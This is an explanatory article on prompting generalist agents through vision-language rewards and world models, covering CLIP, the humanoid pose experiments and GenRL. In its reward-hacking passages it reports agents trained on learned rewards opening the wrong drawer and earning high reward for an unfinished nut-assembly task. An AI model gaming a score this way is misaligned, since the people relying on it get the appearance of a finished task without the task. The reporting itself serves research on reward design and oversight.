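# Giving generalist agents new tasks by prompt, without language annotations: how it works and where it fails

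## What it means to give an agent a task by prompt

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot arm in a kitchen or a simulated figure learning to walk. A generalist agent can do many tasks in many places, so the user has to provide a task specification, which indicates which task to do. Traditionally, this was a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour) or a set of demonstrations. A prompt takes less work to provide, since it is a sentence, a picture or a short video given to the agent after its general training.

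The hard part of giving an agent a task in a sentence is grounding the sentence, which means connecting its words to states and actions in the agent's own environment. A robot's camera images and motor commands contain nothing that links the word "drawer" to a drawer. People can supply that link by describing the robot's recordings in words. Designers can also leave the recordings undescribed and use a model that has already learned the link from captioned images on the internet.

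### Policies, rewards and world models

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the task g, which the prompt specifies, and the history h of what the agent has observed and done so far.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After each step, a reward function returns a number, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of these numbers. They are the only information training receives about what the person wanted. For "open the drawer", the reward might be 1 once the drawer is five centimetres open and 0 before, which is easy to compute in a simulator but harder in a real kitchen. Nobody has a good formula for "tidy up". The main alternative is imitation, which trains the policy to predict a demonstrator's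 actions. It needs no reward, but somebody has to provide the demonstrations.

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of an agent's actions. Zhu warns that researchers use the term loosely, including for video generators and for models that produce observations and actions together. Many world models predict latent states, which are compressed internal descriptions of a situation and require less computation than whole images. An agent with a world model can try out actions in simulation before it moves, or train a policy entirely on predicted experience.

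A world model can learn from data that no human has described. It can learn what tends to happen next from ordinary video. If the recordings include the agent's commands, it can also learn the effects of those commands. Robots log their commands automatically.

### How captions put words and pictures into one space

A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images or videos together with text. The best-known early example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. The length is the same for both networks, so a sentence and a photograph become points in the same space.

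The model is trained to match images with their captions. A batch of N images and their N captions has N² possible image-caption pairs, of which only N are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N, so the model has to pick out each image's caption, and each caption's image, from the whole batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so every step compared about a billion pairs. They had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but found this much less efficient because people describe the same picture in so many ways.

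The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it depends on the direction of the two lists and not on their size. With two entries each, u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, a close match, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

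After this training, a sentence can replace a set of labelled examples. CLIP classified the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, by comparing each one with the names of the categories. It matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which that network had trained. The same comparison can be applied to what an agent's camera shows. If u is the embedding of a prompt and v is the embedding of the camera image, their cosine scores how well the scene fits the words. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this cosine as a reward in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*.

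VLMs also include models that answer questions about an image in words. These models can serve as judges too, by answering questions such as "Is the drawer open?", but they fail in different cases from embedding models.

### What "without labels" leaves in place

Radford and colleagues noticed that four earlier papers all described learning from images paired with text, but each used a different term for it: unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Claims about agents that learn "without labels" are similarly loose. Human judgement can enter at three points, and "without language annotations" rules out only one of them.

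| Supervision | Where it comes from | Does "without language annotations" remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Captions on internet images and videos | Web users, who wrote them for other purposes; they train the VLM | No |
| Text labels on the agent's own recordings | Annotators who watch clips from that robot or simulator | Yes |
| Rewards and success labels | Engineers, sensors, simulators or human judges | No |

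So an agent of this kind still depends on hundreds of millions of human descriptions, though none of them were written about the agent. It can also depend on rewards indirectly. *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) trains its agent on recordings that contain neither text nor rewards, but some of them came from an expert agent that had been trained on particular tasks with reinforcement learning. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly train on videos and actions without language labels and take the meaning of words from a frozen video-language model.

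"Zero-shot" means that the agent does a task without training examples, rewards or demonstrations for that task. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) points out that something must still convey what the task is, so an agent without labels needs instructions.

The older way to ground language was to label the agent's recordings directly. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, started from about seven hours of "play", in which people steered a simulated arm around a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons, with no set task. They cut the play into some ten million windows of one to two seconds. The last image of each window served as its goal, which required no annotation. For 10,000 windows, about 0.1%, they showed the clip to an annotator and asked "How do I go from start to finish?"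 They then trained one policy on both the image goals and the annotators' sentences. Given only sentences, it succeeded in 68.6% of trials across 18 tasks, against 20.0% for a policy trained on conventional labelled demonstrations. Adding a sentence encoder trained on ordinary text raised this to 74.1% and made the policy much less sensitive to unfamiliar synonyms, an early sign that word meanings could come from outside the robot's data. But all the experiments took place in one simulated room with a fixed set of objects.

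A new robot or room requires new recordings and labels. For a single tabletop setting, *Interactive Language* (2022) reports 2,700 hours of data collection on four real robots and 64 crowdsourced annotators, who produced 299,000 labelled clips. *RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of careful human labelling of each step, with its start and end, at about 100 US dollars per hour of video. A general model, GPT-5.6-sol, labelled the steps for $3.51 an hour and got every step right in 46% of episodes. *RoboAtom*'s own method costs almost nothing to run and reached 69%, but it copies labels from one execution of a task to others, so people must first label that task by hand.

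In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a VLM write short captions for robot clips for less than a cent each, and they identify collecting the demonstrations as the bottleneck. Labels can still be poor. *MolmoAct2* (2026) cites one dataset with 104 distinct instructions for 39,350 episodes, and uninformative crowdsourced labels such as "Test run". Mazzaglia and colleagues gave the cost of labelling as a reason to avoid it. By 2026 that reason is much weaker for one-line descriptions of scenes that a VLM recognises. It still holds for precise, timed labels, and probably for surroundings that look unlike anything on the internet, where automatic captions are least reliable.

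### From the intended task to the behaviour

What a person wants passes through several forms before a robot moves:

intended task → prompt → embedding → target or score → behaviour

A person expresses what they want in a prompt, and a vision-language model (VLM) turns the prompt into an embedding. The system uses the embedding either to set target states for the agent or to score the agent's behaviour. The policy then acts to approach those states or raise the score. Some systems merge these stages. For example, vision-language-action models, which are robot policies trained on demonstrations labelled with instructions, map words to movements without a separate score. The resulting movements can still differ from what the person meant.

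Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot: "Put the mug in the drawer with no knives in it."

**A prompt can leave the intended task unclear.** If a ceramic mug and a glass mug stand on the counter, the sentence is ambiguous because it has two reasonable readings that call for different behaviour. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions built around such cases, such as pouring coffee "into a ceramic mug" and "into a mug". ItTreats an instruction as ambiguous if some step of the plan leaves several choices open and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. This depends on the scene, so "pick up the cup" is ambiguous only if the kitchen has more than one cup. A prompt can also be underspecified, meaning that it omits information needed to identify the intended behaviour. The paper's example is "cook something delicious", and our own prompt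 omits what to do with the cold coffee still in the mug. A robot that asked about every gap would be useless. Ivanova and colleagues want it to ask mainly when the answer depends on personal preference, and to wash vegetables for a salad without being told.

**The model grounds the words wrongly.** Even if there is only one mug and it is empty, the phrase "no knives" may still fail, because embedding models handle negation badly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested such models by giving them an image and four descriptions to choose from. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right description stated that an object was present, but only 3% of the time when it stated that an object was absent. Larger versions did no better. A drawer full of knives may therefore match the prompt as well as an empty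 one.

In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on negation to the training captions. People rarely caption a picture with what it does not show, and a training batch seldom contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so matching on the nouns alone is usually enough. A simple classifier could tell negated captions from plain ones with at least 99% accuracy from an intermediate layer of CLIP's text network, but little of this information reaches the final similarity score. VLMs that answer in words handle simple yes-or-no questions about images well, so switching to one of these models can fix much of the problem.

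Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against an instruction. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training raised these rates by 10.2 and 10.9 percentage points respectively, so the success rate alone would have shown only the improvement. Both rates rose because most failed attempts get nowhere and score low, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores well. Training therefore replaced some of the low-scoring attempts with successes and others with wrong-drawer failures.

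When the simulator's record of the task supplied the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. The robot could therefore learn the right behaviour, and the score was at fault. The same problem appeared on a physical arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a starker case, in which an agent received high rewards from a VLM for a nut-assembly task it never completed.

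**The skill was never learned.** The robot may have a clear prompt, a correct embedding and an accurate score and still drop the mug, because nothing in its experience resembles gripping one. Mazzaglia and colleagues found that their agent needed some expert recordings before it could do the more complex tasks. Gaps in experience can be small and hard to foresee. In Lynch and Sermanet's simulated room, the arm sometimes got stuck after twisting into an awkward position that the people steering it during play had probably avoided. A person could free it by typing more instructions, but these could only draw on movements it had already learned.

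## Rewarding a simulated humanoid with an image-text model

The simplest way to turn a sentence into behaviour is to use the similarity score itself as the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues tried this in 2023 on a humanoid in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They specified each task with only one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

The simulator draws a picture of the figure at each step, and CLIP compares the picture with the sentence. The reward is the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

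R(s) = cos(CLIP_L(l), CLIP_I(ψ(s)))

Here s is the simulator's state, ψ(s) is the picture of that state, l is the sentence, and CLIP_L and CLIP_I are CLIP's text and image networks. Training updates only the policy.

Only the reward is zero-shot here. CLIP can score a new sentence immediately, but the humanoid has to be trained again for each new task, which took 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps.

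### Goal-baseline regularisation

The floor, background, colours and camera angle in a picture of a kneeling robot also affect its embedding, and therefore the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to reduce their influence with a second prompt, the baseline, which describes the scene without the task. For the humanoid, the baseline was "a humanoid robot".

Let g, b and x be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the picture, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The regularised reward is

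R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(x) + (1 − α) x − g‖²

where proj_L(x) is the point on the line nearest to x, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 this is the plain cosine again, because ‖x − g‖² = 2 − 2(x · g) when both vectors have length 1.

To see what the correction removes, split x into p, its nearest point on the line, and q, the remainder, which lies at right angles to the line. The reward becomes

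R = 1 − ½ ‖p − g‖² − ½ (1 − α)² ‖q‖².

The term with p depends on how far the picture lies along the direction from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling". The term with q covers everything else in the picture, and its weight falls to a quarter of the original at α = 0.5 and to zero at α = 1. Since the two descriptions differ only in the word "kneeling", the direction between them should correspond to kneeling and little else. The researchers could not be sure that it captured everything relevant, so they left α adjustable. Most intermediate values worked better than either 0 or 1.

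The correction helped in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. With the usual plain graphics, CLIP's score peaked in roughly the right place but varied so unevenly elsewhere that the agent could not learn from it. After the researchers added realistic textures and the correction, the score followed the slope of the hill, and the agent succeeded every time at most values of α. They also removed the rule that ends an episode early, because in CartPole, a similar task in which the agent balances a pole, the episode normally ends when the pole drops. An agent could therefore learn to balance from any positive reward, regardless of the sentence describing the task.

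### Eight poses

No formula defines a good lotus position, so a person had to judge the humanoid. For each pose, the researchers trained with four random seeds and chose the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. One researcher watched 100 episodes and estimated how many of each episode's 100 steps the humanoid spent in the pose. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the steps. The researchers used the first prompts they tried and no regularisation.

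| Prompt | What the rater required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Seated, knees on the floor and pointing outwards, feet inwards | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up" | Standing without falling | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | Standing, both arms raised | 100% |
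| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | On the floor with legs stretched out sideways | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | Both hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | Only one leg touching the floor, in balance | 0% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | Arms crossed, not just hands touching | 0% |

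Ratings from a single person, who is also an author, are weak evidence for an exact percentage. *VLM-RM*, the team's own post about the work, acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and invites readers to watch the videos (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023). A reader on the forum LessWrong did so and noticed that the figure usually fell over after reaching the pose. One of the researchers replied that the CLIP reward typically drops when the figure falls, so a steadier policy would have scored higher. In this case the reward was right, but training had not found the best behaviour.

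### Realistic pictures and larger models

Success at kneeling depended heavily on how the simulator drew the scene. With MuJoCo's original colours and camera, the humanoid succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours for the figure and background raised this to 91%, and then moving the camera to a fixed position, angled slightly downwards, raised it to 100%. The sentence and the body were the same in all three versions, so most of the early failures came from how CLIP scored the images. The researchers explain this by noting that CLIP was trained on internet images, which look little like a bare simulator.

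Later work supports this. Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *ViSTa Dataset*, found that three models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, judged household tasks more accurately in real videos than in simulated ones. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GROVE*, kept the cosine reward but did not use the simulator's images. They trained a small network to predict, from a pose, the embedding CLIP would give a realistic rendering of it. They also had a language model write explicit constraints on the joints, because a CLIP score cannot enforce precise positions.

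The size of the CLIP model mattered as well. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel with four different models. It succeeded in 100% of episodes with the largest, ViT-bigG-14, and in none with the other three. They also measured the rewards directly by labelling a set of pictures as kneeling or not kneeling and computing the correlation ρ between the labels and CLIP's scores. From this they calculated the EPIC distance, a measure of how much two reward functions disagree:

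D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A distance of 0 means that the scores match the labels perfectly. The distance shrank steadily as the models grew, even though the success rate jumped from 0% to 100%. A small improvement in a reward can therefore decide whether an agent learns a task at all, and it is hard to predict when this will happen. However, the evidence covers only one pose and two training runs per model. The researchers expected similar results for the other poses but did not test this because human ratings were too expensive.

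Regularisation helped less with the humanoid than with the car. It brought the kneeling scores closer to the human labels, mainly for the smaller models, but the three poses that had failed without it still failed.

### Why some poses failed

Rocamonde and colleagues give two explanations for the failures. Standing on one leg may be very hard or even impossible for this figure because its feet are round, and a better reward would not fix that. Standing with hands on hips or with arms crossed looks much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish such similar postures. If so, a figure that just stood normally would have received almost the full reward for crossing its arms.

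A single camera view can also hide errors in a pose. In *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) searched 2.5 million poses of a similar humanoid for the best match to each of 256 descriptions. When they scored only the front view, the humanoid in the best match for "holding a blue box" seemed to be next to the box, but the side views showed that it was far away. Other poses had a misplaced leg hidden behind the body or would have toppled over. Averaging the scores from three cameras removed many of these errors.

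Movement is harder still for a model that scores one picture at a time. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a CLIP score to the ordinary task reward for nine humanoid tasks. On a simple balancing task, the average return rose from 257 to 654 out of a possible 1,000, but on running it fell from 648 to 15. Running requires the legs to alternate, while the CLIP score is highest for repeating the pose that looks most like a picture of running. The CLIP model was ViT-H-14, one of the models that had failed to teach kneeling in 2023. A larger model might have lowered the return less, but it would still have had no information about the order of the pictures. The paper's method, which scores short videos from several angles, reached 749 on running.

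Video alone does not solve the problem. Wybitul and colleagues also tested whether models could match videos to descriptions that listed the same actions in different orders. CLIP and the video model ViCLIP did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o did better, but its score fell by about half on sequences of eight actions.

### Google DeepMind's version

Two months after the humanoid experiment, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind used CLIP models to train agents that could follow many different instructions (*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, 2023). In Playhouse, a simulated home, the agent had to find objects, lift them or put them near other objects. On a simulated Android phone, it had to open apps. Each policy received the instruction as an input, and the researchers tested it on goals left out of training.

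They turned the cosine into a yes-or-no reward. For a picture o and a goal l, they compared the goal with a set of alternatives l′:

p = exp(cos(o, l) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(o, l′) / τ)

The sum runs over all the goals in the set, and τ controls how strongly the best match dominates. The agent received a reward of 1 if p exceeded a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. The alternative goals serve a similar purpose to the baseline sentence in the humanoid experiment, because anything that raises the similarity to all the goals equally cancels out. They also add human knowledge, since the researchers chose them from goals they knew were achievable in that environment.

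Larger models again gave better rewards. When Baumli and colleagues increased model size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the models identified successes in recorded Playhouse episodes more accurately, and agents trained on their rewards scored higher on the simulator's own measure of success. This evidence is stronger than the kneeling result because it covers more tasks and doesn't rely on a human rater.

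Size has since become a less reliable guide to a reward model's accuracy. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes from real robots in *RoboReward* and found none that did well across all tasks. Two fairly small models that they had trained specifically to score robots, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, came first and fourth, ahead of much larger general models. In their simulated tests, more accurate reward models still tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy and policy performance.

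The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. On the phone, a description of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of Gmail on Android", worked better than a command such as "Open Gmail". Baumli and colleagues suggest that this is because captions usually describe what a picture shows and rarely contain commands. The humanoid prompts were also written like captions, with "a humanoid robot kneeling" in place of "kneel". In 2026, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* reduced false positive rewards by rewriting the instruction to fit a few demonstrations.

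Baumli and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, where the CLIP reward would rise while the true reward fell. They did not see it "within the training budget", although the two rewards never matched exactly. Lindner and colleagues were surprised to find little evidence of it too. Some behaviour in their early experiments with smaller CLIP models had looked like reward hacking, but it disappeared with larger ones. Their finding is more convincing because they picked the policies with the highest CLIP reward and then had a person check the results. If tricks had been the easiest way to get a high score, the rater should have noticed them. But neither group trained its agents for long enough, or on enough kinds of task, to show that the rewards would remain reliable under more optimization. Lindner and colleagues call this the first major open question.

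### What a better model would leave unsolved

Rocamonde and colleagues expected better models to remove most of the failures they saw. A model that can distinguish crossed arms from hanging ones would reward the right pose, and one that works well on simulated images would not need realistic colours. But they noted that the reward would still be wrong whenever the sentence does not contain enough information about what the person wants.

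In the paper's table, the kneeling prompt is less specific than the test for success. The prompt, "a humanoid robot kneeling", also fits a robot on one knee, but the rater accepted only poses with both knees on the floor. The trained humanoid happened to kneel on both. If it had knelt on one, it would have failed the test despite matching the prompt. A more accurate image-text model would not prevent this, since nothing in the prompt favors two knees over one.

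The researchers expected this risk to grow with more complex tasks, which are hard to describe in a single prompt. They suggested using a model that could discuss the task with the user before training, and monitoring the trained agent independently of the model that rewarded it. Lindner and colleagues describe the setup as a "toy model" of using one AI system to oversee another, and say they would not rely on it alone to align a powerful system.

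## How GenRL turns a prompt into a target inside a world model

The humanoid of 2023 had to practise every new pose in the simulator, and CLIP scored one picture at a time. GenRL, the 2024 system by Mazzaglia and colleagues, moves the practice into a learned world model and gives the agent a short sequence of states to aim for. A sentence goes through these stages:

sentence → text embedding → aligner → video-like embedding → connector → target states → reward → policy

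The aligner and the connector are new networks. The embeddings come from InternVideo2, an existing video-language model. The world model and the policy training largely follow DreamerV3, an agent that learns from experience predicted by its own world model.

### The world model

GenRL's world model trains on recordings of images and actions. Let xₜ be the image at step t, aₜ the action and sₜ the latent state. The model has four parts:

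- The encoder q(sₜ | xₜ) turns an image into a latent state.
- The sequence model hₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁) updates a running summary h of everything so far.
- The dynamics predictor p(sₜ | hₜ) predicts the latent state from that summary, without the image.
- The decoder p(xₜ | sₜ) turns a latent state back into an image.

A latent state is a set of discrete variables, each with its own probabilities over a fixed list of values. Training minimises

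L = Σₜ ( KL[ q(sₜ | xₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ] − E[ log p(xₜ | sₜ) ] ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The KL term falls when the prediction from past states and actions agrees with the encoder's output for the actual image. The other term falls when the decoder can rebuild the image. Without this reconstruction term, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent state.

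GenRL's encoder receives only the current image, whereas the encoder in earlier models of this family also received the running summary, h. Each latent state therefore describes a single moment, and all information about time stays in h. This suits the next step, in which another network has to produce latent states from a prompt that has no action history.

### From a video embedding to latent states

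InternVideo2's video network turns eight frames of video into an embedding of 768 numbers, and its text network turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. GenRL keeps both networks frozen.

The connector predicts latent states from an embedding e. To train it, the researchers take eight frames from the agent's recordings, compute their embedding with InternVideo2 and their latent states with the encoder, and minimise

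L_conn = Σₜ KL[ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, e) ‖ q(sₜ | xₜ) ].

The encoder stays fixed during this step, so the connector has to adapt to it. The recordings need no text because both sides of the comparison come from the same frames. After training, the connector can turn the embedding of any short video into a sequence of states in the agent's environment. A clip of a person running should produce states of the simulated figure running, if InternVideo2 gives similar embeddings to that clip and to a clip of the figure running.

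For comparison, the researchers also built WM-CLIP, which works in the opposite direction. Its "reversed connector" predicts an embedding from a latent state, and the reward is the cosine similarity between that embedding and the prompt's. This is essentially the 2023 method applied inside a world model.

### The gap between text and video embeddings

The connector has only received embeddings of videos, and a sentence's embedding lies in a different place. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate regions. All of CLIP's embeddings have length 1, so two at right angles are 1.41 apart. The centres of the two regions are 0.82 apart. They found the same gap in models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

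The gap exists before training starts. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so any two get similar embeddings. In a random ResNet, an image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. The cone's direction depends on the random weights. Liang and colleagues initialised one network 25 times, fed it the same data each time, and got 25 different cones. A vision-language model has two networks, so it starts with two cones. Training it to match images with captions does not bring the cones together, because the right caption only has to be nearer to the image than the wrong ones, and all of them can be far away.

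Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, wrote the difference between the embedding of an image and that of its caption as

e_image − e_text = c + ε,

where c is the same for every pair and ε is random noise. They also found that c lies at right angles to the directions in which the embeddings vary. On a standard set of captioned photographs, the average offset between CLIP's images and captions had a length of 0.83 and hardly changed from one group of 100 pairs to another.

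Such an offset does little harm to a cosine reward, since it changes the score by nearly the same amount for every picture. It matters much more when a second network takes the embedding as input, because that network has never received embeddings from the text region.

The gap has persisted. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction accounts for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the centres in CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model. Whether removing the gap helps depends on the method. Subtracting the full average from each side raised image classification accuracy by 2.47 percentage points, but deleting the main direction and rescaling the embeddings lowered it by 9.14.

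### Training the aligner without text

With captions for the agent's recordings, a network could learn to turn text embeddings into the matching video embeddings. GenRL has no such captions. Zhang and colleagues dealt with a similar shortage by adding noise to the embeddings while training the network that uses them, so that it learns to tolerate inputs slightly out of place. Mazzaglia and colleagues wanted to keep the connector free of noise, because noise makes it less accurate on clean video embeddings. They trained a separate network, the aligner, to undo the noise:

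L_align = ‖ e_video − f(e_video + noise) ‖².

At test time, the aligner f receives the embedding of a sentence in place of a noisy video embedding.

This training gives the aligner no information about where text embeddings lie, so it is not obvious that the method should work. A likely explanation follows from the geometry Zhang and colleagues described. Random noise pushes an embedding in every direction, including many in which video embeddings never vary. To undo the noise, the aligner has to remove components that video embeddings don't have. The constant offset between text and video embeddings is one such component, because it is at right angles to the directions in which embeddings normally vary. Mazzaglia and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the measurements behind it come from CLIP and photographs, not from InternVideo2 and simulated robots.

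GenRL performs poorly without the aligner. Feeding text embeddings directly into the connector lowered the average score over all 35 tasks from 0.76 to 0.17. Scores fell in every environment, most steeply for the four-legged robot, from 0.91 to 0.17. Adding the same aligner to two methods that only compare embeddings barely changed their scores, which went from 0.67 to 0.68 and from 0.40 to 0.42. This fits the explanation above, that the gap causes problems for a network that takes embeddings as input but not for a cosine comparison between embeddings.

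Because the aligner learned only from the agent's own videos, it has the side effect of pulling any sentence towards something that could occur in them. A prompt with no counterpart in the environment still produces a target, and no stage of the system flags the mismatch. For the prompt "swan pose", the kitchen robot's target showed the arm imitating a swan.

### The reward

The connector's output is a sequence of target states, and the policy should visit states like them. Mazzaglia and colleagues first state this as a matter of minimising the distance between two probability distributions, one over the states the policy reaches and the other over the target states. KL divergence would be the natural measure, but they found that a cosine made learning faster and more stable. The reward for reaching a state is

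r = cos( g(s_agent), g(s_target) ),

where g is the first layer of the decoder, which turns the discrete latent state into a list of numbers. The 2023 reward compared a picture with a sentence. This one compares two states of the same world model, so by this point no text is involved.

Comparing the sequences step by step causes a timing problem. For example, the prompt may ask a figure lying on the ground to run. The target sequence begins with the figure already upright, and getting up may take longer than the eight frames that InternVideo2 covers. The agent would fall behind the target at once and receive misleading rewards.

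GenRL therefore finds where the two sequences match best by sliding the first eight target states along the agent's imagined trajectory and picking the starting point with the highest reward. Before that point, it compares each of the agent's states with the first target state. From that point on, it compares the two sequences step by step. When the target is running, an agent that starts on the ground is rewarded first for getting closer to the first state of the run, and then for running.

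### Learning in imagination

For each prompt, GenRL trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates future reward. Both learn from trajectories generated by the world model, so the agent takes no further steps in the simulator. The world model takes about five days to train, and training for each new prompt then takes less than five hours. Methods without a world model took about seven hours per task. The researchers estimate that the time saved makes up for training the world model after about 60 training runs. They reach that number quickly because they repeat each task with ten random seeds.

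GenRL needs a separate policy for each prompt, as in the humanoid experiment, so its agents cannot act on a new prompt without further training. It also needs a separate world model for each environment. The general-purpose parts are the procedure and what InternVideo2 has learned about words.

Agents that learn in imagination normally start each imagined trajectory from a real recorded moment. GenRL also has a "data-free" version that needs no recordings at this stage. It creates starting states by sampling random latent values, which often produces nonsense, and by passing random embeddings through the aligner and the connector, which produces more coherent situations. It then runs the world model for five steps, mixing the policy's actions with random ones, so that the running summary contains information such as speed.

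The data-free version scored slightly lower overall but higher on the kitchen tasks, and it cut training time to less than three hours. It would let someone teach new behaviours to a published world model whose training data is private. Only this last stage, learning the behaviours, is data-free, because each world model had already learned from 1.8 to 3.6 million images.

### Scores on 35 tasks

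The researchers tested GenRL in four movement environments (Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped and Stickman) and one object-handling environment, Kitchen. They made Stickman by adding arms and a head to Walker. In Kitchen, a robot arm opens a microwave, switches on a light, turns on a burner and slides a cabinet door. The recordings deliberately included 14 of the 35 tasks. The researchers used the simulator's reward functions only for evaluation, scoring each policy on a scale where 0 is an agent that acts at random and 1 is an expert trained on that task.

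| Method | 14 tasks in the data | 21 other tasks | All 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRL | 0.80 | about 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Reversed connector (WM-CLIP) | 0.70 | about 0.65 | 0.67 |
| TD3, the best method without a world model | 0.41 | about 0.4 | 0.40 |

The middle column is derived from the other two because the paper shows those results only in a bar chart. All three methods use InternVideo2. TD3 is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and its reward here is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the last few frames.

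The comparison with the reversed connector is the most informative, because both systems use the same world model and video-language model. On the 14 tasks in the data, GenRL scored higher on 11, equally on two and lower only on the burner (0.62 against 0.78). Turning the prompt into a sequence of states therefore seems to work better than turning states into embeddings, although GenRL's temporal alignment may account for some of the difference.

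GenRL's weaker results have different causes. Its target sequences tend to move slightly even when the task is to reach a fixed state, which lowers its scores in the kitchen, where it scored only 0.46 on turning on the light. The researchers could have used a single target state for such tasks but preferred to use one method for all tasks. GenRL scored only 0.35 on making the Stickman run, and the version with the reversed connector did no better.

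Video embeddings appear to matter most for movement. When the reversed connector used SigLIP, which scores single images, instead of InternVideo2, its average score fell from 0.70 to 0.30, and its score for the Walker's running fell from 0.70 to 0.05. This agrees with the later finding that a CLIP reward for single images ruined a humanoid's running. But SigLIP and InternVideo2 differ in more than the number of frames, and the researchers had tuned their prompts for InternVideo2, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of video by an unknown amount.

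### Unseen tasks and video prompts

The 21 other tasks include kicking, boxing, headstands and lying down. Mazzaglia and colleagues say these were not "deliberately included" in the training data, but about a third of the recordings came from an exploration agent that sought out unfamiliar situations, and it may well have lain down or stood on one foot. All 21 are poses or movements, and none takes place in the kitchen. The result is good evidence that GenRL can find and recombine behaviour that nobody labelled, but much weaker evidence that it can handle new kinds of task.

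In a further experiment, the researchers trained world models for the Walker on different parts of its data and tested each on nine tasks. The full data gave the best results, followed by the exploration data alone. Recordings of running were more useful for other tasks than recordings of walking or standing. Even with a model trained only on standing, where little changes, the Walker could learn to lie down or sit on its knees. Variety seems to matter most, though the exploration data also contained twice as many images as any single-task set.

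GenRL also accepts short videos as prompts. The researchers tested this on six tasks, including a walking quadruped, a kicking stickman and an opening microwave. The clips included drawings, realistic footage and AI-generated video, with different camera angles and sometimes different bodies from the agent's. Scores were about as high as with text. A video prompt doesn't need the aligner because its embedding is already a video embedding. The user also doesn't have to find the right words, but which features of the clip count then depends on how InternVideo2 embeds it. Someone who demonstrates a slow, careful walk might want the walk, the slowness or both.

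### The wording of the prompts

The paper's appendix lists the prompts, and many of them are not what a person would naturally say to request the task.

| Task | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Walker or Stickman sits on its knees | "praying" |
| Quadruped runs | "spider running fast" |
| Cheetah runs | "running like a quadruped" |
| Stickman runs | "robot run fast clean" |
| Burner is lit | "the burner becomes red" |
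| Walker flips, forwards or backwards | "doing backflips" |

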